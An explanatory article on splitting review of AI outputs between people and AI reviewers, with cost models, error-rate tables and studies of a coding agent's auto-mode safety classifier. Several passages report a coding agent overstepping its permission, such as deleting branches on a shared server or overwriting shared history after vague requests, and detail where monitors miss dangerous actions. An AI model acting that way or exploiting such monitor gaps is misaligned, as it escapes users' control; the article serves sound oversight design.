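# Dividing the review of AI outputs between people and AI: cost, process, responsibility and incentives

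## What reviewing AI output involves

Reviewing AI output means checking it and then accepting, correcting or rejecting it. People have long reviewed each other's work this way, as when an editor reads a reporter's copy or a senior engineer reads a junior's code. Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that senior engineers used to read code in less time than their junior colleagues took to write it, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it. An AI system can now write a thousand lines in seconds, and people read no faster. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the load on each reviewer doubled.

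Other AI systems now do much of the work of reviewing AI outputs. An AI reviewer is a model used to check outputs rather than produce them, though companies sometimes use the same underlying model for both jobs, in separate runs with separate instructions. A human reviewer is a person who checks outputs and can accept, reject or change them. Most review arrangements use both.

### What gets reviewed

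Some of the AI output that people review never reaches a customer and is used to train the next model. A rater reads a question and two or more answers that a model has written, and picks the better one. Training then pushes the model towards answers like the chosen one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If two answers to a tax question are both wrong, the clearer one may win, even though the rater has done the job as asked. The mistake harms nobody at the time, but it reaches people later through what the model learned from it.

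Reviewers also check finished work, such as a code change or a report. Software teams usually review a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main body of code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line pull request that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the part of a service that confirms who a user is. The company's AI reviewer flagged the line as critical, and the engineer fixed it before adding the change to the code. Reports take longer to check. Tate and Yang's *Like drinking from a firehose* describes office workers who can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, in fields where they have no expertise. The expert who has to endorse the report then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it.

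An agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files itself, also produces actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The command was fine as code, but a reviewer of actions has to ask whether the user authorised it, which can be hard to tell when the request is vague.

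### Before release and after it

An output is released when it starts to have effects, such as when code is merged, a report goes to the client, a command runs, or an example enters the training set. Reviewers can block a bad output before release, but afterwards they can only detect the damage and repair it.

Early review would be plainly better if it caused no delay, but an agent that stops for permission every few minutes is not much use to anyone who wants to leave it running. The need for early review therefore depends on how well somebody could undo a mistake. In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files inside the user's project with no check beforehand, because version control keeps earlier versions that a developer can inspect and restore. Most commands that could affect anything outside the project go to an AI reviewer before they run. Some of those effects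 are hard to reverse. If an agent posts a password on a public site, the owner can change the password but cannot make anyone forget it. Mistakes in training data are also hard to undo, since a developer can delete a bad example from the data set but cannot simply remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

Timing also limits how thorough a check can be. Software can spend twenty minutes examining a pull request, but a check on an agent halfway through a task has to finish almost at once.

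A review done before release may not have the power to block it. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* explains that the AI reviewer posts comments on a pull request but neither approves nor blocks it. A person makes that decision, so an error the software correctly finds will still be released if nobody acts on the comment.

### One hundred outputs

Most of the terms used in review fit in one small table, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs and an AI reviewer reads them all. Suppose also that somebody knows the truth about every output, which almost never happens in practice.

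| | Flagged by the AI reviewer | Passed by the AI reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs (a serious error) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good outputs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of outputs that contain a serious error before any review, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that a reviewer stops, here 8 of 10, or 80%, assuming for now that every flagged output is stopped. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of *good* outputs that the reviewer flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Engineers call the catch rate "recall", the miss rate the "false-negative rate" and the false alarm rate the "false-positive rate".

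Only 8 of the 17 flagged outputs are bad, so this reviewer's flags are wrong slightly more often than right. Its false alarm rate is still 10%, because that rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. If the base rate of bad outputs fell to 1 in 100 and the reviewer still flagged good and bad outputs at the same rates, only about one flag in thirteen would be right.

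The tolerable number of false alarms depends on who has to deal with them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes opposite priorities at OpenAI. When the company trains a model to write code, it uses automatic checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts over-sensitivity. When a review tool comments on the work of practising developers, the company accepts a lower catch rate to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a tool that raises too many.

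The 17 flagged outputs, of the 100 reviewed, now need a second look. Escalation means passing an item from an AI reviewer to a stronger reviewer or to a person. Each level in the sequence is a tier, and tiers usually run from cheap and fast to expensive and slow. Coverage is the share of all outputs that a tier reviews. If every flagged output goes to a person, the AI tier has 100% coverage and the human tier has 17%.

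The person can make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise six of the eight bad outputs that the AI reviewer flagged and approve the other two. The two tiers together then stop six bad outputs out of ten, a catch rate of 60%, although the AI reviewer flagged 80%. A second tier that reads only what the first one flagged can clear up false alarms, but it cannot catch bad outputs that the first one passed.

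The two bad outputs among the 83 that passed are the troublesome ones because nobody has a reason to open them. To estimate how much the AI reviewer misses, people can check an audit sample, drawn at random from the outputs it passed. A small sample provides little information. If a person draws ten of the 83, there is about a 77% chance that the sample contains neither of the bad ones.

Counts from real deployments are available for some cells of the table, but not all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can touch. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, a coverage of 7.2%, and approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex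 found a safer way to carry on, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Anyone with the log can calculate coverage and escalation from figures like these. Calculating the catch rate also requires knowing how many of the 713 approved actions, and of the 9,280 that no reviewer saw, should have been stopped. People do not always agree on what counts as a bad output, so even the base rate depends partly on who is judging.

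### What an AI reviewer is

Ordinary programs can do some of the checking. A linter, for instance, scans code for known kinds of mistake by fixed rules, and a test suite runs the software and compares the results with the expected ones. Both are cheap to run and repeatable, so they should come before any review by a model. Osmani would give a change to a configuration file a linter and a glance, and a change to a payments system the full set of checks: tests, two different AI reviewers, the person who owns that system and a security check.

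The simplest AI reviewer is a classifier, a model that returns one label from a short fixed list, such as "allow" or "block". It can be a small model trained for that job on labelled cases or a general language model. Claude Code's action check, for example, uses Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's general models. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and first outputs only a yes or no. It reviews the same material again only if the first output is to block, and this time it can reason before answering.

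A model given written criteria works more like an examiner with a marking scheme. It receives the output and a description of what counts as good or bad, and returns a score, a critique or a preference between two candidates. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the output under review, $C$ is the material supplied with it (criteria, reference answers, perhaps a partial record of how the output came about) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Apart from what the model picked up in training, $x$ and $C$ are all it has to go on. Suppose an agent reports that it has updated a customer database and that all tests passed. The model can judge whether the report hangs together, but it cannot open the database. Nor can it reliably tell whether a dosage in a medical summary agrees with current prescribing information, unless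 somebody put that information into $C$.

An agent that runs checks can open the files, rerun the tests or search the documentation before it gives a verdict. You et al. describe this process as a loop. At step $t$, the reviewer has a state $s_t$, which summarises everything found so far. It takes an action $a_t$, such as running a test, gets back a result $o_t$, and uses it to update the state to $s_{t+1}$. The verdict is based on the final state. To count as this kind of reviewer, a system must at some point obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgement in the light of another check. Asking one model the same question five times and taking a vote doesn't qualify, even if the five copies are labelled as different experts.

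The categories overlap in practice. The action check in Claude Code returns a classification, as a classifier does, but it also uses a long set of written criteria. Anthropic's code reviewer has several agents examine a change, each looking for a different class of fault, and then tests their findings against what the code does. Teams can add their own criteria in a text file, such as a rule that every new entry point to the software must have a test.

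An AI reviewer of any type may share the blind spots of the model whose work it checks. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that the MIT researcher Christian Catalini and his co-authors consider using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut, but one that can fail because two systems that rest on the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Agreement between two such models is weaker evidence that the work is correct than agreement between two reviewers who tend to make different mistakes.

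### Why an AI check costs so little

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic lists its Sonnet 5 model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 at half those prices. To compare two answers for training, a model might read 3,000 tokens, covering the question, the answers and the criteria, and write 300 tokens to give a verdict with a short reason. On Sonnet 5, the reading would cost $0.006 and the writing $0.003, for a total of just under one cent. AfterQuery, which is not a neutral source because it supplies training data, cites estimates of several dollars for a careful comparison by a human rater, which would be several hundred times as much.

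Nearly all of the person's price is time. A trained rater reads at a human pace and earns a wage throughout, while a model gets through the same pages in seconds and a company can run a great many copies of it side by side. Checking can also take less work than producing. Trębacz and colleagues argue in their 2025 article on code that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-aimed checks. One failing case is enough. (Proving that a change is *right* is a much bigger job, and a cheap check doesn't do it.)

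AI review costs more when the reviewer looks for evidence. Anthropic says its code reviewer costs $15 to $25 for an average review, and a team that sets it to run after every update to a pull request pays again each time. ZenML's *AI-Orchestrated Code Review System at Scale* (2026) reports that a lighter system built by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare averages $1.19 a review. If an engineer costs an employer $100 an hour, $15 to $25 buys 9 to 15 minutes of their time. At that rate, the AI review is still far cheaper than a close human reading of a long and tangled change, though it may well cost more than a human reading of a three-line change. None of these prices includes the time people spend on whatever the AI reviewer flags.

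### Four questions to settle

Whoever divides review between people and AI has to decide which tier reads which outputs, when to escalate an item to a person, and what to keep away from the AI reviewer altogether. Osmani, who is enthusiastic about AI review, still leaves it to people to judge whether a change was worth making.

The price per check is a small part of the cost of reviewing AI output. Errors that slip through add to the cost, and so do good outputs that sit in a queue. Myers (2026), in *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work*, advises business owners to write down, before they automate anything, who will check the result, how long the check should take and what happens when it fails. He recommends timing the check on a hard case rather than a polished demonstration.

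Some errors will get through review, like the two bad outputs in the table. The accountable person is the person or organisation that must answer for them. The AI reviewer can't fill this role because, as Tate and Yang note, the law treats AI tools as property, which cannot incur duties. The accountable person is most often the organisation that deployed the tool, but it can be the vendor if the tool was faulty, or whoever supplied bad data. It is much easier to name the accountable person before an error than after it.

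Finally, someone has to pay for the review. When a client buys the output, the price can include it, but much AI output has no buyer. Volunteers who maintain free software receive AI-written contributions whether or not anyone funds the review, and the people who benefit from a careful check are mostly users who will never know it happened.

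## Working out what a review costs and what it saves

The total cost of a review arrangement is the money spent on checking, plus the money spent on redoing whatever the reviewers block, plus the damage from errors that get through:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{checking} + \text{redoing blocked items} + (\text{misses} \times \text{cost per miss})$$

Misses include bad outputs that nobody looked at. Spending on checks and redos appears in somebody's budget, but the damage from misses is easy to leave out because it often affects a different person weeks later. A review's saving is the total cost without it minus the total cost with it, counting checks, redos and misses in both. The saving is negative if the review costs more than the damage it prevents.

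Even before anyone counts misses, checking and redoing can use up most of what AI seems to save. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, gave AI models 220 tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare the results with work by human experts. They then estimated the cost of a simple routine, in which an expert has the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

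$$\text{expected cost} = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ is the cost of the expert's review, $H$ is the cost of the expert doing the whole task, and $w$ is the chance that the model's work is good enough. On $M$ alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 looked 474 times cheaper than an expert. Once the costs of reviewing its work and redoing inadequate work were included, it was 1.18 times cheaper. For the older GPT-4o, the ratio fell from 5,172 to 0.90, so it would have cost less for the expert to do the task without the model.

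The estimate is harsh on the models because it rejects all work that graders liked less than the human version, even though they most often called GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker. But it also favors the models by leaving out the cost of serious errors that the expert overlooks. Graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

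A better model raises $w$ but does not change $R$. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the same data that review time alone would limit GPT-5's speed advantage to 3.6 times, even if every draft were perfect.

### Ten thousand outputs a week

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week, and 200 of them (2%) contain a serious error. A human reviewer takes 12 minutes per output at $100 an hour, so each check costs $20, and catches 70% of the bad outputs. An AI reviewer costs $0.10 per check, catches 85% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If it checks every output, it flags 170 bad ones and 490 good ones, or 660 in all. Redoing an output costs $5 and always produces a good one.

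The example also assumes that people never raise false alarms and that the two reviewers' errors are independent, so a person is as likely to catch a bad output that the AI missed as any other bad output. Assuming independence is optimistic, because reviewers often make mistakes on the same hard cases.

The company could arrange its review in five ways:

| Design | Spending | Misses | Total at $1,000 a miss | Total at $10,000 a miss |
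|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 200 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| People check everything | $200,700 | 60 | $260,700 | $800,700 |
| People check only what the AI flags | $14,795 | 81 | $95,795 | $824,795 |
| The system redoes everything the AI flags | $4,300 | 30 | $34,300 | $304,300 |
| The system redoes the flags and people check the rest | $191,205 | 9 | $200,205 | $281,205 |

Having people check every output costs $200,000, plus $700 to redo the 140 bad outputs they catch. If people check only the outputs that the AI flags, the costs are $1,000 for the AI, $13,200 for 660 human checks and $595 to redo the 119 outputs that people confirm are bad. Redoing every flagged output without a human check costs $1,000 for the AI and $3,300 for the redos. Having people also read the 9,340 outputs that the AI passed adds $186,800, plus $105 to redo the 21 bad ones they find.

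If each missed bad output costs $1,000, having people check everything costs more than having no review. A person has to read about 71 outputs to catch one bad one, and at $20 a check, that comes to roughly $1,430. AI review costs about $25 for each bad output it stops, including redos, so it is worth running unless a miss costs less than that.

The same reasoning shows when to add people after the AI. Only 30 of the 9,340 passed outputs are bad, so a person reads about 445 of them for every error caught. That makes each catch cost about $8,900. Redoing the flags and stopping there is the cheapest design if a miss costs less than that, and paying people to read the rest is cheapest if it costs more. In general, a check is worth buying when

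$$\text{price of the check} < \text{chance the output is bad} \times \text{catch rate} \times (\text{cost of a miss} - \text{cost of a redo})$$

As the AI reviewer improves, human checks on the remaining outputs become less likely to save more than they cost. The $8,900 figure is probably too low, because it assumes people still catch 70% of errors after reviewing hundreds of error-free outputs.

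### When people clear the AI's flags

Many companies would have a person look at each flag before anyone acts on it. That seems careful, but in the example it raises the number of misses from 30 to 81. As with the hundred outputs earlier, the second reviewer can lose catches but not add any, so the combined catch rate is

$$0.85 \times 0.70 = 0.595$$

or 119 of the 200 bad outputs. The person approves the other 51 that the AI had correctly flagged.

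In return, the company avoids redoing 541 items, which are the 490 false alarms and those 51 errors. The human checks cost $13,200, and the 51 errors do $51,000 of damage at $1,000 a miss. The total is $64,200, or about $119 for each redo avoided, so having people clear the flags is cheaper only if a redo costs more than that. If a redo costs $5, the company spends $20 on each human check to save at most $5. Even if the person never made a mistake, the checks would save money only if a redo cost more than about $27.

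The GDPval tasks were worth $398 of expert labour on average, so having an expert redo one because of a false alarm would be expensive. Blocking a good output can also do harm that a redo can't repair, such as when a reviewer wrongly suspends a customer's account.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that every redo works. If 2% of redone items were bad, the same rate as the originals, and nobody checked them, redoing all 660 flagged items would add about 13 misses. Redoing them all would still be the cheapest design at $1,000 a miss, but human clearing would be cheaper if more than about 11% of redos failed. That is possible when the flagged items are the hardest ones for the system. A company can estimate the failure rate by checking a few dozen redone items.

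A second AI model can clear flags for much less than $20. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap decision model that could only pass an item or send it to a full language model for a second look. The cheap model detected 91% to 95% of the cases with deliberately planted errors. Together, the two models used 15% to 22% fewer language-model tokens than having the language model judge everything. But the second model can still wrongly clear errors that the first one caught, so the share of errors caught by the pair is the first model's detection rate multiplied by the share of its correct flags that the second model upholds.

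### Putting a price on a miss

The cost of a miss is usually the hardest to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for content moderation, where reviewers decide whether posts and videos break rules. Most of the team works at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. They calculated the cost of a human review by multiplying the time it takes by the reviewer's hourly rate. For a miss, they projected how much business the company would lose from customers leaving because of undetected errors.

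By this method, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a miss. The totals in the paper imply that a miss costs between 85 and 93 cents, so a human review can't save much. Even a reviewer who was always right would be worth calling only if the AI was wrong on at least 64% of the items sent to them. In the running example, where a miss costs $1,000, a review costs one fiftieth as much as a miss, so the same reviewer would be worth calling if the AI was wrong on at least 2% of the items.

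The method is easy to copy, since most companies know their wages and have some idea of what a lost customer costs them. But it counts only losses to the company, so a child seeing a violent video adds nothing to the figure unless an advertiser leaves because of it. Bachar and colleagues also assign the same cost to every error, though they acknowledge that real costs vary with severity.

The paper's cost formula counts each avoided loss twice, and anyone copying it should correct this. It adds the cost of a miss for each error that the system lets through, and also subtracts that cost for each error that a person catches. If a miss costs $1 and a review costs 64 cents, catching an error saves 36 cents, but the formula's total improves by $1.36. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, the paper reports a cost of $38 with its method and $132 with the best simpler method. That difference overstates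 the money saved. The fall in the number of items sent to people, from 331 to 148, doesn't depend on the formula in the same way and is more useful to a company planning its staffing.

A company that can't estimate the cost of a miss can instead work out how high that cost would have to be to change its decision. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes per hundred tasks, or 600 minutes for each extra error. The tool is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. The $8,900 in the running example is also a break-even cost. Managers who can't agree on the exact cost of a miss may find it easy to agree that it is far below or far above $8,900.

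Lijo also works out how often an AI has to be wrong before checking its work is worth the time. Suppose an error that is present takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average, $R$ minutes to repair, and $c$ minutes to deal with later if it escapes. If a draft has probability $q$ of containing an error, the first minute of looking finds it with a probability of about $q/\kappa$ and saves $c - R$ minutes when it does. Looking is worthwhile only if

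$$q > \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and dealing with it later takes 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. By the same calculation, a careful checker should stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to about that level. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors left in it until the AI's error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops altogether. The exact result depends on how quickly the chance of finding an error falls, and Lijo has not tested it on people.

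Getting the error rate wrong can let mistakes through review. In a small experiment, Lijo gave an AI reviewer business briefs with nine figures each to check against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through.

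### Costs outside the price of a check

The price given for one check often leaves out the reading a good check requires. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares AI systems that review scientific papers. The simplest system read a heavily shortened paper of about 6,500 tokens for around 2 cents. Two more elaborate systems cost about 50 cents a review. In one of them, an optional search of related research used another 313,000 tokens and would have added about 97 cents, roughly tripling the price. Human reviewers need context too. The professionals who graded the GDPval tasks took over an hour for each comparison, and some tasks had up to 17 reference files.

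Waiting for a review costs money even when nobody is working on it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes projects where the median wait for a first human review was often measured in hours. If each output in the running example lost $2 of value while it waited for a person, having people check everything would cost another $20,000 a week. AI reviewers can be slow too. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports that adding a language model to a system that detects malicious software doubled the average cost per case and raised accuracy by 0.0041 on a combined score from 0 to 1. The model examined 31% of cases. The delay that only the slowest 5% of cases exceeded rose from about a fifth of a second to almost 23 seconds, which is a long time to let ransomware run.

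The formula already includes false alarms, but their cost is easy to underestimate. When the company in the example redoes everything the AI flags, it spends $2,450 of the $3,300 on outputs that were fine. When people check the flags, it spends $9,800 of the $13,200 on outputs that were fine.

Reviewers have to be found and trained before they check anything. For GDPval, OpenAI put its experts through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks for the full set. At 12 minutes a check, reading all 10,000 outputs takes 2,000 hours a week, or about fifty full-time reviewers for the company in the example. Reading only the 660 flagged outputs would take between three and four reviewers. An AI reviewer may also need preparation. Someone had to supply labels for the roughly 800 videos and 3,500 text decisions that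 Bachar and colleagues used to train the model that decides what to send to people.

Repeat reviews raise the cost of checking a code change. sysdesign-wiki, which relays Cloudflare's figures, reports 131,246 AI reviews of 48,095 changes over 30 days, or about 2.7 reviews per change. At Cloudflare's average of $1.19 a review, checking each change costs about $3.25. A spending limit can contain these costs, but some reviews may be missed. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, once an organisation reaches its monthly cap, the company's tool skips the review and posts a comment explaining why.

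### What checks cost in 2025 and 2026

The most direct comparison of human and AI prices comes from video moderation. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, also from Zefr, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) had people and six AI models check the same 1,500 videos for subjects such as drugs or violence, using at most the first minute of each. Human review cost $974, or 65 cents a video, while the models cost between $25 and $459, or 2 to 31 cents a video. The more expensive models were no better. For example, GPT-4o cost $419 and did slightly worse overall than GPT-4o-mini, which cost $25.

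Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $56 and caught 98% of the risky videos, while people caught 97%. But 16% of its flags were wrong, compared with 2% of people's. Based on the paper's figures, it wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the safe videos, more than the 5% in the running example. More than half the videos in the test were risky. On a platform where only 2% are risky, most of such a model's flags would be false alarms.

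Short text is faster to check. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assumes that a moderator reads 100 short posts an hour and that three moderators read each post. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, each reading costs 20 cents, so each post costs 60 cents to review.

Expert judgement costs much more. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) studies the review of scientists' competing proposals for instrument time at the Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility in the United States. A human review of one proposal costs about $54.90 and an AI comparison of two proposals costs $0.0046, so the human review costs nearly 12,000 times as much. But a budget should compare the cost of ranking all the proposals, because people score each proposal once, whereas the AI compares every proposal with every other. Ranking 70 proposals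 takes the AI 2,415 comparisons, so human review of all 70 costs 346 times as much as the AI ranking.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviews of whole scientific papers cost from $0.34 to $2.41 on systems billed by the token. Giving one AI reviewer detailed instructions instead of a bare request made its reviews cost about five times as much and take about six times as long. These figures exclude the cost of judging whether the reviews were right.

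| Item checked | Reviewer | Price per check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a minute of video | Person | $0.65 | Levi and colleagues |
| Up to a minute of video | AI | $0.02 to $0.31 | Levi and colleagues |
| Research proposal | Person | $54.90 | *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* |
| Pair of research proposals | AI | $0.0046 | *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* |
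| Scientific paper | AI | $0.34 to $2.41 | *Auditing AI peer reviewers* |
| Code change at Cloudflare | AI | $0.98 (median) | sysdesign-wiki |
| Code change, Anthropic's tool | AI | $15 to $25 (average) | Anthropic |

These prices can change which design is cheapest. Suppose the error rates in the running example stay the same but a human check costs 65 cents, as in video moderation. Having people read what the AI passed would then save money once a miss costs more than about $294, instead of the original $8,900. At $54.90 a check, a miss would have to cost more than about $24,400.

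The price of the AI reviewer matters just as much. If it cost $20 a check, about the average for Anthropic's tool, checking all 10,000 outputs would cost $200,000. With the same catch rate and a cost of $1,000 per miss, the total would be $233,300 if the company redid everything the reviewer flagged, which is more than it would cost to skip review. At that price, the reviewer would have to catch far more, or the company would have to use it only on outputs where a miss would be expensive.

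## Deciding which checks go to AI and which to people

In the running example, an AI check costs ten cents and a human check costs twenty dollars. The AI is always cheaper, so price alone can't decide which items a person should see. Five other considerations can: whether anyone can undo the output, whether there is a clear standard to check it against, how much harm a missed error would do, whether the law requires a person, and which reviewer does better on the same items. It makes sense to go through them in that order because a team can settle most of them by thinking about its outputs, while the last one takes measurement.

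### Undoing, standards, harm and law

An AI reviewer's misses are easier to tolerate on outputs that people can readily undo, since a person can still check them later or check only a sample. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 scale for the harm an agent does, based on how reversible and how large the harm is. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one a business runs on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

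Whether a mistake is reversible can depend on facts that the output doesn't show. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless if the developer has saved everything, but may destroy a day's work if they haven't. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before it runs such a command and passes the result to the AI reviewer.

An AI reviewer also needs something to compare the output with. *WebCompass* (2026) checked three AI judges' scores for web-page coding against people's scores on 200 samples. All three judges agreed with people more closely when the task was to edit or repair an existing page than when it was to build a new one, probably because a repair has fewer acceptable answers. The gap was small for the strongest judge, whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.93 with people's on every kind of task. For the cheapest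 judge, the correlation was only 0.76 to 0.81.

A clear standard can still be incomplete. Tests, for example, check a program only on the cases that somebody thought to write down. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports on 6,973 changes to Django, a framework for building websites, that had passed their tests. Of these, 1,162, or one in six, were rejected under a stricter set of verdicts. An AI reviewer that only confirmed the tests had passed would have accepted all 1,162.

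Some checks, such as whether an apology to a customer has the right tone, depend on what a particular person wants. A better model doesn't help much with these, because only that person knows what they want.

How much review to buy depends on how much harm a miss would cause. In the running example, it was worth paying people to read the outputs the AI had passed only if a miss cost more than about $8,900. But few companies face the same cost on every output. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 weekly outputs are payments to outside accounts, where a miss costs $50,000, while a miss among the other 9,500 still costs $1,000. The error rates are the same in both groups, and the system redoes whatever the AI flags.

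| Who reads the outputs that the AI passed | Outputs people read | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $107,800 |
| People read the payments | 467 | $64,645 |
| People read everything | 9,340 | $222,255 |

Having people read only the payments takes about 93 hours a week, compared with 1,868 hours for everything, and prevents most of the expensive misses. The split works only if someone can tell before review which outputs people should read. This is easy for payments but harder for code, where a one-line change can break the login system.

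If the law requires a person to make or review a decision, a person must do so whatever the cost, though an AI can still check the item first. Companies may also keep people involved as a precaution in regulated fields. Claude Code sessions now usually start in auto mode, but Anthropic has them start with the user approving actions in organisations that have applied its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Developers there can still switch to auto mode.

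### How auto mode divides the work

In manual mode, Claude Code asks its user before most actions that could change something. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with a sequence of steps, and the early steps involve no reviewer.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, are on an allowlist and run without review. Commands also skip review if the user has approved them in advance with a narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Edits inside the project also skip review, except for edits to certain protected files in the current version of Claude Code.

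The remaining actions, such as shell commands and changes to files elsewhere, go to the AI reviewer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no pass, with instructions to err on the side of blocking, then reasons about each flagged action and either upholds or clears the flag. If it upholds the flag, it blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions. If an unattended session has no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without it.

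Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two passes together when it introduced the system:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears about 11% of the correct flags on dangerous actions. Whether it is worth using depends partly on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The reasoning check then prevents about 810 false alarms and lets roughly one more dangerous action through, so it is worth using unless a miss costs more than about 800 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs ten cents in tokens and delay,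 that threshold is only $80, and deleting somebody's database costs a lot more than that. The calculation leaves out the users who would turn the whole system off if, without the reasoning check, it blocked one harmless action in twelve.

The 17% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

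In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, even though it sounds like approval. The AI reviewer is weakest at judging permission because permission depends on what the user meant. The current rules are meant to make permission explicit. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite.

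*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this kind of case, using 128 requests written so that the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. It examined 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the AI reviewer never saw. On the 160 actions it did see, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the harmless ones.

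Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload. That seems right, since they tested only ambiguous requests. But a user who gives vague instructions gets much less protection than one would expect from the 17%. The result also weakens the case for letting through every edit inside the project. A developer can restore an edited file, but the edit may already have had effects elsewhere.

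### People and the AI reviewer on the same commands

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The AI reviewer then judged the same commands.

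The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the AI reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a person to confirm each of the AI's blocks, as when people clear an AI's flags, would have stopped only 137 commands. Letting either reviewer block a command alone would have stopped 943, six more than the AI by itself. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, as the running example assumes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI allowed. They caught six, so the human check added less than half of what that assumption predicts.

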